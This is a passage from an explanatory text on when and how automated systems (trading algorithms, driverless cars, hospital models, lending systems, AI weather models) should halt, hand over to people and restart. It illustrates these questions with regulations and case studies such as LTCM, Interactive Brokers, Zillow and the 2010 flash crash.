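### When the whole market stops

US exchanges also halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls steeply from the previous day's close. The NYSE gives the levels and times below, and the last column shows what each fall would cost the trading system.

| Level | Fall in the index | Halt before 3:25 p.m. | Halt from 3:25 p.m. | Loss on 80 units |
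|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | None | 5.6 |
| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | None | 10.4 |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | 16 |

After a halt, the exchange collects orders and reopens with an auction. The official summary, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, describes the halts as cross-market, so the system can't send its order to another exchange instead. Trading in index futures also stops, so the system can't use them as the usual hedge.

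The SEC notes that Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls 7 per cent, recovers after the halt and falls 7 per cent again, trading continues until the fall reaches 13 per cent.

A trading system shouldn't rely on these halts to limit its losses. With 80 units, it reaches its tolerable loss of 10 when the index has fallen 12.5 per cent, just before Level 2. The Level 1 halt comes earlier, but it prevents the system from selling for at least 15 minutes, and the auction sets the next available price. After a Level 3 halt, the system keeps its position overnight. Its plan should cover being unable to trade, and the only reliable preparation is to hold a position small enough that it could bear the loss if it couldn't sell.

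### Bringing a driverless car to a stop

Designers of automated cars specify in advance the conditions in which a car may drive itself. This *operational design domain* can cover weather, time of day, types of road and geographical area, and leaving it is a reason to stop. The domain resembles the support of a trading archive, the range of conditions its data cover, but designers write it down instead of estimating it from data. A car can therefore be inside the domain and still meet a situation without precedent, such as a carnival float coming the wrong way down a street on a dry, sunny afternoon.

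The fallback state is the *minimal risk condition*, a term from J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June the entry required only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The later definition is much easier to meet, because almost any stop reduces the risk compared with driving on blind.

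A 2022 analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society finds a second ambiguity in J3016. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its driving software, the rest of the car and the road. The *expected* condition ignores the software's limits but still takes account of the other two. Suppose a car's software can brake but can't change lanes, and there is an empty hard shoulder alongside. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, but a reasonable observer would expect the car to stop on the shoulder. The standard's definition corresponds to the attainable condition, so the less the software can do, the easier its target is to meet. The same problem arises in trading, where a system that can only cancel orders could count as safely stopped while still holding 80 units in a falling market.

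A standard from ISO (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to this condition. The simplest is a straight stop. In an in-lane stop, the car stays in its lane while braking, and more capable cars can pull over to the shoulder. The standard gives tests for the two simplest types and rules for choosing between them, but doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop.

The current UN rules use the term *mitigated risk condition*. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They were not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958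 agreement object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

The US, Canada and China take part in a parallel agreement instead of the 1958 one, and the forum adopted the same requirements under it. Each country has to put the rules into national law through its own procedure, but can report that it is unable to, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

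*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between cars that rely on a person to take over and cars that don't. If a car relies on a person who is missing or doesn't respond, it must bring itself to the mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that both kinds should aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not somebody is on board to help.

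Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the rules set out when a car must reach the condition but not how or where. It expects a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. This flexibility makes sense because the best place to stop depends on the road and on which parts of the car still work. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers don't have to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, partly because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. Stopping in a fast lane could then count as a success, and regulators would have less data on the stops they most need to study.

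UNECE's record of the negotiations, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), describes rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety argument and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already allows a person on board or at a remote desk to ask a self-driving car that has stopped in a bad place to move to a better one nearby. The software still drives, at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed the car covers 100 metres in a minute, enough to clear a junction. The trading equivalent would be to sell part of the position at once and the rest slowly over several days.

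### Switching off a model in a hospital

A hospital that suspends a model returns to ordinary care, in which nurses take regular measurements and doctors interpret them. The Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 could do this immediately. This fallback is safe only if the hospital has fully maintained ordinary care. If a ward had reduced its routine checks because it relied on the software, switching the software off would leave patients with less protection than before the hospital bought it.

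Somebody also has to tell every shift that the alerts are off. Work already begun because of an alert needs review too. If an alert led a doctor to start antibiotics, the halt shouldn't cancel them, but a doctor should check whether the reason for giving them still holds.

A simpler rule can take over part of the work. Many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. A pandemic that changes what fever means affects this score too, but a fever adds at most 2 points, and the usual threshold for an urgent review is 5. A doctor can also see exactly how many points come from temperature and ignore them if necessary, which is much harder with a complicated model.

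Hospitals also have to decide who has the authority to stop a model, which trading firms usually settle in advance. A ward nurse is often the first to notice that a model has gone wrong, and in Michigan the pause followed complaints from nurses. But a nurse may have no power to stop the model, and a committee that has the power may meet only once a month. One compromise is to let the senior nurse or doctor on duty suspend the alerts for a day, and require the committee to confirm or reverse the decision before the suspension ends.

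### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score individuals' credit or triage emergency patients. Share trading isn't on the high-risk list, and cars come under vehicle-approval law instead.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so such plans are one way of meeting the duty. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if there is reason to think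 the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

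The articles don't define a safe state or set a test for restarting. A lender could satisfy the stop button wording by installing a button that freezes every application, even if nobody is available to decide them.

### Handing over to people

The time people need to take over varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. UN Regulation 157, a rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways, gives an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself, which wouldn't have been enough for the slowest participants.

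The EU's 2022 regulation avoids the problem for fully automated vehicles that also have a driver's seat, which may change between automatic and manual driving only at a standstill. Where a safe resting state exists, it seems sound for the system to reach that state before handing over. The trader who takes over on day C would then start with 36 units and an hour to think, instead of 80 units and an urgent phone call.

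Pilots can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, so they depend on practice, which automation reduces. There is some evidence that automation also erodes doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If skills do fade this quickly, an organisation should have its staff decide some ordinary cases without help, even though the system could decide them more cheaply.

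An organisation can have skilled reviewers but too few of them. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and its system abstains on 2 per cent of them, or 200. A review takes 15 minutes, and each reviewer completes 25 a day, so the lender's ten reviewers can handle 250. The spare capacity of 50 would be ample if abstentions were independent of each other, because their daily number would then typically vary by only about 14.

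A shock makes many applications unfamiliar at once. In the table, the higher rate is assumed to last five working days and then return to 2 per cent.

| Share of cases on which the system abstains | Cases for review per day | Reviewers needed | Backlog after five days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 3,750 | 75 |
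| 40% | 4,000 | 160 | 18,750 | 375 |

At 40 per cent, the backlog from one bad week takes about a year and a half to clear, because the lender has spare capacity for only 50 cases a day once conditions return to normal. If the ten reviewers tried to keep up during the shock, each would have 56 seconds per case. With no time to think, they would probably approve or reject by habit.

The queue grows because the model's estimates have become unreliable, so a lender that relaxes the system's threshold in response would be trusting those estimates more when it should trust them less. Chow's rule nevertheless seems to support relaxing the threshold. Suppose delay drives away a good borrower, so abstaining costs 1,000 instead of 200. The rule then approves applicants with up to a 10 per cent estimated chance of default instead of 2 per cent.

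Cases that exceed the reviewers' capacity should therefore get a cautious default that the lender chose beforehand, such as a small loan or a promise to decide within a month. Reviewers can take the 250 cases in which delay would do the most harm. In this example the queue grows without limit once the abstention rate passes 2.5 per cent, so that rate is a natural trigger for halting the whole class of decisions. Above that rate most applicants are waiting anyway, and announcing a halt at least lets them look elsewhere.

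### Deciding when to restart

The simplest restart rule is to resume after a fixed time. This suits a market circuit breaker because the pause itself can help, by giving buyers time to read the news and send orders to the auction. But the end of the pause doesn't show that the cause of the halt has gone. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reports that South Korea's circuit breaker was triggered twice on 23 June 2026, as the main share index fell by nearly 10 per cent. A forecasting model doesn't change on its own during a halt, however long it lasts, so waiting is useful only if somebody uses the time.

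The novelty score is a poor guide as well, because it can fall as soon as the crisis days themselves enter the archive.

A system can restart without evidence about outcomes if a faulty reading caused the halt. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, allows a car to continue immediately if it only seemed to have left its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error. After a genuine stop, the car may leave the minimal risk condition if a driver switches it to manual and drives it away. A trading system could likewise distinguish a corrupted price from a real crash, provided it confirms the correct price from a second source.

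After a genuine shock, the best evidence that a halted system works is new outcomes, which are slow to collect. Suppose the trading system used to predict the direction of the index correctly 60 per cent of the time and has halted after a run of errors. Testing whether it now does better than a coin toss takes about 150 daily forecasts, or seven months. That gives a useless model a 5 per cent chance of passing and a model that is still right 60 per cent of the time an 80 per cent chance. If each forecast covers 20 trading days, 150 non-overlapping outcomes take about 12 years to collect.

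If the operator retrains the model during the halt, the new version also needs testing before it goes live. For trading algorithms in the EU, RTS 6 requires such testing for any substantial update, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the release.

*Shadow running* collects outcomes without risk. The system issues decisions every day, nobody acts on them, and the operator later compares them with what happened. This works well for a small trader, whose orders would hardly have moved prices. For a sepsis model, it avoids the treatment that live alerts lead to, which changes the outcomes the model is meant to predict, but it doesn't show whether nurses could cope with the number of alerts. It fails almost completely for a lender, because declined applicants produce no outcomes.

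The lender has to risk some money to learn anything. It can approve a limited number of applicants for smaller loans, which lose 1,000 on default instead of 10,000. One possible target is 149 loans without a default, the number of clean precedents that would justify automatic approval at the 2 per cent threshold. If the true default rate is 15 per cent, those loans would lose about 22,000 in total, compared with 220,000 at full size, and the first default would typically be among the first seven loans. But a good model would often miss the target, because even with a true default rate of 1 per cent, 149 loans in a row would be free of defaults only 22 per cent of the time. Smaller loans may also attract different borrowers, so the results might not apply to full-sized ones.

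A *staged return* applies the same idea to any exposure whose size can be varied. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm to set limits on the number of instruments, the size of orders, the positions and the number of venues when it first launches a trading algorithm. The trading system could hold up to 20 units during its seven-month trial instead of running in shadow mode.

If the index moves by 1 per cent a day and the forecasts are right 60 per cent of the time, a full holding of 80 units would earn about 24 units of value over 150 days. Shadow running would earn none of this. A trial with a holding of 20 units would earn 6 if the model has recovered, and lose 6 if its forecasts are now right only 40 per cent of the time. Keeping the count of wrong forecasts running, with its alarm at 6, would end a failing trial after about 21 days on average, with a loss of roughly 0.8. However, a recovered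 model would have about a 70 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm at some point in the trial.

Because of those false alarms, one alarm during the trial should probably send the system back to shadow running for a few weeks, and a second should end the trial. The plan should also require the system's owner to decide whether to rebuild or retire it if it hasn't passed within a year. Otherwise the fallback state becomes permanent without anyone having chosen it.

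## Systems that kept acting through a shock

An automated system can fail to stop when it should in at least four ways. It can make a confident forecast about conditions outside its historical data, or run on software that can't represent what is happening. The outcomes that would reveal its errors can arrive too late. Even after an alarm, it may be unable to reduce its exposure. Most real failures combine several of these problems, including those at a hedge fund in 1998, a broker in 2020 and a property company in 2021.

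### Positions too large to leave

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a US hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. Many of its trades were bets that the price gap between two similar assets would shrink. People ran the fund, but they used statistical models to judge how much risk it could bear. The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the central bank and two market regulators.

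LTCM earned about 40 per cent a year in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to investors, leaving it with $4.8 billion in capital, but it apparently kept its positions the same size.

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought those that were safest and easiest to sell. The gaps that LTCM had bet on widened in many markets at once, by far more than was likely under models fitted to calmer years.

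The simultaneous moves mattered as much as their size. If a fund holds $n$ equal bets, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and with correlation $\rho$ between any two, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 20 uncorrelated bets, the fund's risk is $0.22\sigma$. If the correlation rises to 0.7, the risk almost quadruples to $0.85\sigma$, even if no single bet has become riskier.

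LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion by the end of July. In August the fund lost another $1.8 billion, which left $2.3 billion to support more than $125 billion of assets. A further loss of 1.8 per cent of those assets would have used up the remaining capital.

In September LTCM tried to sell its positions but found them too large. Several of its futures positions each made up more than 5 per cent of all contracts outstanding, and a few well over 10 per cent. Its lenders were also demanding more collateral. On 23 September fourteen of the firms that had traded with LTCM agreed to take it over, at a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund.

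Some warnings were visible before the shock. LTCM's managers knew the size of its positions and its borrowing in January. By the end of July, before Russia's default, they also knew that it had lost 15 per cent of its capital in seven months.

A distance measure could have given another warning in August. Suppose a detector tracks 20 markets that used to move independently, and one day they all move by two standard deviations. In any one market, a move at least that large happens about once in 22 days. But the squared Mahalanobis distance for all 20 is 80, compared with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.3. The alarm would have been clear, but by then other investors were already selling and LTCM could no longer exit its positions cheaply.

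LTCM's managers did not know in advance when Russia would default or that price gaps would widen everywhere. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets acknowledges that it is judging "in retrospect" when it says LTCM and others underestimated this possibility. But the managers could have asked in January what the fund would lose if all its bets went wrong together. They didn't need to predict the crisis to ask this, and the answer might have persuaded them to hold smaller positions.

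### A price the software rejected

On 20 April 2020, the price of US crude oil for delivery in May fell below zero for the first time. The pandemic had cut demand and storage was scarce, so holders of the contract paid others to take it. The contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel.

Customers of Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, held related contracts whose payout depended on this price. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes how the program that distributed market data rejected negative prices as errors. Customers therefore couldn't see the real price or enter an order to sell below zero. The firm accepted the CFTC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

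The broker also had an automatic safeguard that normally sold a customer's positions when the account no longer held enough money to support them. But the program that valued the accounts didn't receive the negative prices either, so it overstated the value of accounts that held oil contracts, and the safeguard didn't act. As with a frozen price feed, the safeguard failed because it used the same data as the system it was meant to protect.

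A second fault let customers take on too much risk as the price fell. Before buying one type of contract, they had to have a deposit, called *margin*, in their account. The software calculated it as

$$\text{margin}=\min(\text{value of the contract},\ \$8{,}462.50)$$

This cap would make sense if prices couldn't fall below zero, because a buyer could then lose no more than the contract was worth. Suppose a customer has $8,462.50 and the price is $1 a barrel. A contract for 1,000 barrels is worth $1,000, so the software lets the customer buy eight contracts instead of one. At the settlement price, each contract loses $38,630, and all eight lose about $309,000. According to the CFTC, customers were able to open more than three times as many contracts as the usual deposit would have allowed.

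Nothing inside the firm stopped the losses, which were fixed at settlement at 2:30 p.m., 22 minutes after prices had turned negative. The firm estimated that affected customers lost more than $82.57 million. It compensated 272 of them, an average of about $304,000 each, and paid a $1.75 million penalty.

The best warning came from the exchange rather than the price data. It published notices about possible negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and in the third it offered firms a system for testing their software. Interactive Brokers had begun testing changes to its software but hadn't switched them on for oil. It could not have known at the time that it had until 20 April, or how far below zero the price would go.

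The filter that rejected the prices was a crude novelty detector, but it only discarded the unprecedented values while other programs kept running. A safer design would treat a rejected price as a sign that the account's value is unknown, block new purchases and alert a person. That person would still have had a difficult choice, because with settlement minutes away, waiting also carried a large risk.

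The firm enabled negative prices within two days. It also stopped customers from opening new positions in these contracts during their last five trading days, which reduces exposure even if no one foresees the next strange price.

### Houses bought before the results came in

Zillow, a US property website, started buying houses directly from their owners in 2018, aiming to resell them within a few months after minor repairs. Before making an offer, it used software to forecast the resale price.

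House prices rose during the pandemic at a pace with few precedents, and in the middle of 2021 the rise slowed. Zillow, meanwhile, had sped up its buying. It reported buying 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and selling 3,032. At the end of September it owned about 9,800 and had signed contracts to buy another 8,200.

In October Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses for the rest of the year, and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate them. On 2 November its management closed the home-buying programme and said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than expected. Zillow wrote off $304 million on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to recover, and predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy.

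An error monitor works slowly when a company buys houses to resell. If a house takes four months to renovate and resell, a company buying at Zillow's third-quarter pace acquires about 13,000 houses before it learns how the first one did. Until then, its results come from houses bought earlier, and those results look good in a rising market. Zillow's second-quarter sales had been more profitable than planned.

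Faster signals exist, such as cuts in asking prices and the time houses spend on the market. A novelty score could also have flagged the rapid price growth, but it would probably have done so for a year or more. Buying was profitable for most of that time, so a system that halted at the first alarm would have missed those profits. It is obvious only in hindsight that growth would slow in that particular quarter.

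Zillow's forecasts may have caused only part of the loss. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had also raised offers to buy more houses. Opendoor, a larger rival, bought houses through the same months without shutting down, which suggests that the change in the market wasn't the only cause.

Zillow's exposure kept growing after it stopped signing new contracts. It owned 9,800 houses and had contracted to buy another 8,200, for a total of about 18,000. At its third-quarter rate of sales, these would have taken a year and a half to sell. A limit on exposure should therefore count signed commitments as well as current holdings. If the trading system in the running example holds 80 units and has orders outstanding for another 60, its limit should apply to all 140.

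### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Each of these failures happened once, so nobody can rerun it with different historical data. Weather researchers can approximate such a rerun by deleting precedents from a model's training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days. It learns from a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers used a threshold of 988 hectopascals, which in these data roughly separates Categories 3 to 5 from the weaker Categories 1 and 2.

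| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with a pressure below 988 anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no samples with strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 in that basin |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 in that basin |

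They trained five versions of the network on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Each version made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions.

The versions trained on the full and randomly reduced data forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The versions trained without strong cyclones failed. All their forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) showed it weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, a few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. Since randomly removing data did little harm, the failure came from the missing storms, not the smaller amount of data.

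The same versions were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. An operator looking at average accuracy would have had no reason to distrust them.

Several of the warning signals described earlier would also have worked poorly. Disagreement between forecasts was little help, because all 255 forecasts of Lee, from five separately trained networks, had the same error. A check on pressure alone, applied to the whole globe, would have raised no alarm, because winter storms outside the tropics often have equally low pressure. Those storms form by a different process, with a looser link between pressure and wind, so they were not useful precedents. A check that combined pressure with location would probably have worked once a storm was strong.

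But half of the test forecasts started one day before each storm crossed the threshold. The pressure was still within the range of the training data, and only the outcome was new. A measure of how far the inputs were from the training data might not have raised an alarm until the next day. Sun and colleagues did not test such measures, but they call for research into signs that a forecast is failing.

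The model did better when its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. Versions trained without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the versions trained on the full data. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had learned from fewer strong storms. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51 per cent of the cyclones removed in the main experiment.

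A precedent from elsewhere can help if it came from the same process as the current event. A trader might use crashes from other countries this way, but market crashes are much less certain to share one mechanism.

### What later weather studies found

A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examines a real storm that brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai in April 2024. That was almost twice the area's maximum in the training data, 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33.

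The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers conclude that the models learned from those storms, a process they call *translocation*. They found no evidence of *extrapolation* from weaker storms. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because the researchers adjusted existing models instead of training new ones without the similar storms. Even locally, the wind and humidity were each within their past range, and only their combination was new.

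Other researchers have tested whether AI models can forecast local records in general, with conflicting results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading AI models with a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere. The conventional model was more accurate at almost all forecast lengths on more than 160,000 heat records from 2020, counted separately for each place. The AI models underestimated the temperatures, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record.

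Even a perfect forecast can produce part of that pattern. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and the forecast correctly gives an average of 39 with a standard deviation of 1. On the 16 per cent of such days that break the record, the temperature averages 40.5, so the forecast average looks 1.5 degrees too low. On days above 41 degrees, it looks 2.4 degrees too low. The apparent error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, because the test selects days on which the temperature was unusually high.

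*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and tests AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of one figure. It scores every case, whether or not a record was broken, so that false alarms count too. On heat and cold records in 2022, the AI models beat the leading conventional ensemble at almost every forecast length. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for heat and confirms it with readings from weather stations.

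The ranking of weather models also depends on how they are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the AI models generally rank higher when the score weights false alarms more heavily than misses. The conventional model it examined tends to rank higher when the test includes only events that turned out extreme. A designer who compares stopping rules must likewise decide how heavily to weight false halts against missed ones.

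The selection problem hardly affects the cyclone experiment, because the versions trained on strong storms were tested on the same 20 storms and did much better. The tests on local records are also easier. Each record is for one place and one calendar month, so a record temperature for March may be ordinary for July, and the training data may contain far hotter days elsewhere. A model that succeeds on such records may still fail on an event that has no counterpart anywhere in the training data.

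Newer AI models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the best model located storms more accurately than the conventional ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that gains a day or more of lead time over leading operational models in forecasting both strength and path. Its developers trained it on a worldwide database of past cyclones. Neither study removed precedents from the training data, so these results show how well AI can forecast extreme storms when it has precedents to learn from.

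### Which remedy fits which failure

The table compares three kinds of protection for the four ways of missing a halt.

| Failure | Check on distance or evidence | Monitoring of errors | Exposure limit set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident forecast outside the record | Works if the inputs are already unusual | Works after some bad outcomes | Reduces the loss |
| Event that the software can't represent | Works only on unfiltered data | Fails if the software discards the outcome | Works if its calculation doesn't share the fault |
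| Outcomes that arrive too late | May give an early warning, or years of false ones | Too slow | Works if it counts commitments |
| Exposure that the system can't reduce | Alarm comes too late to sell cheaply | Alarm comes too late to sell cheaply | Works if it was low enough before the shock |

An exposure limit is the only one of the three that can help in every row of the table, but it lowers returns in good years. With half the positions and the same capital, LTCM would have lost roughly $0.9 billion in August 1998 instead of $1.8 billion, and a 40 per cent annual return would have been about 20 per cent.

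Better detection would have been of limited help, because Interactive Brokers had 17 days' notice from the exchange and LTCM's managers could see the fund's borrowing. Both firms needed to set a limit or change their software before the known possibility occurred. These are famous failures, though, so they can't be used to estimate how often a system keeps acting through a shock and does well.

### A model that people switched off

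The University of Michigan Hospital, which switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, had several advantages over these companies. One was that nurses could see the model was failing without waiting for outcomes, because there were too many alerts. The study of 24 US hospitals mentioned earlier found that after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

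A program could have tracked that ratio and notified someone within days. The hospital relied on complaints instead, and weeks passed before the pause. A person would still have had to interpret the alarm, since a higher ratio could mean either a faulty model or sicker patients.

Stopping was also easy because the hospital had nothing to sell first and no contract obliged it to act on future alerts. Once the alerts were off, the model could cause no more false alarms, and ordinary care continued. LTCM and Zillow had to find buyers for their holdings before stopping could have the same effect.

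Whether the pause helped patients is unknown, because the hospital had no comparable group of wards that kept the alerts on.

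## Stops that made matters worse

Stopping was easy for the Michigan hospital, but it does more harm when other people depend on the system or its task can't wait. A firm that stops buying shares protects its own capital but leaves sellers with one fewer buyer. When an autopilot disconnects, someone still has to fly the aircraft. In four cases between 2009 and 2025, automatic stops worked largely as their designers intended but probably still made a bad situation worse.

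### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, an asset manager began to sell about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. According to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., the futures fell by more than 5 per cent.

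That fall caused automated systems to pause at many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares. The pauses gave staff time to check whether the price data were wrong and how much their firms could lose. Some firms resumed trading with smaller orders or less favourable prices, and others withdrew completely. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they left many shares with almost no buyers.

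Many investors also had *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes the regulators' early view that these orders may have made the lack of buyers worse. The same drop in prices therefore made some systems sell while others stopped buying. Some of the sell orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices as low as one cent that firms posted because they were required to quote a price, without expecting to trade at it. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' values minutes earlier. An order with a minimum price, like the one suggested for day C, would have stayed unfilled until prices recovered.

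At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped all trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Unlike the firms' own pauses, this one stopped the sellers too. The futures began to recover when trading resumed, though many of the worst trades in individual shares happened in the minutes that followed.

The role of the asset manager's order is disputed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted manipulating the futures market with orders he meant to cancel, and US authorities said his activity had contributed to the crash.

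The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They also banned stub quotes. Price bands later replaced the pauses. The bands block trades too far from a share's recent price and halt trading only if the price stays at the edge of its band. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists another official lesson, that high trading volume doesn't mean a large order is easy to sell. Volume is therefore a poor way for the trading system in the running example to estimate its exit cost.

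### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent ended it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. These thresholds were two percentage points apart, while the first two US levels are six points apart.

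On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5 per cent level at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and six minutes after that the index reached 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m. and the second at around 10 a.m., half an hour after the market opened. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* gives these times and reports that the regulator suspended the mechanism that night and that the Shanghai index rose 1.97 per cent the next day.

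Many analysts blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it locks them in, making the halt more likely (Sharecast, *China suspends stock circuit breaker rule*). Two levels so close together would strengthen this effect, because after the first halt traders know the market may close within minutes.

The two days alone don't prove that the halts made matters worse. If the index had been equally likely to fall another two points or to regain two, it would have fallen 7 per cent on both days one time in four. The speed of the fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because bad news and sell orders can build up during a halt. Suppose the index normally moves by 3 per cent a day, spread evenly over four hours of trading. The chance of a further two-point fall within six minutes would then be about one in 40,000, but it rises to about one in 40 if the 15 minutes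 of the halt count as trading time. Prices also move more than usual in a panic, which would raise the chance further.

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai index also fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January and by more than 6 per cent on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force.

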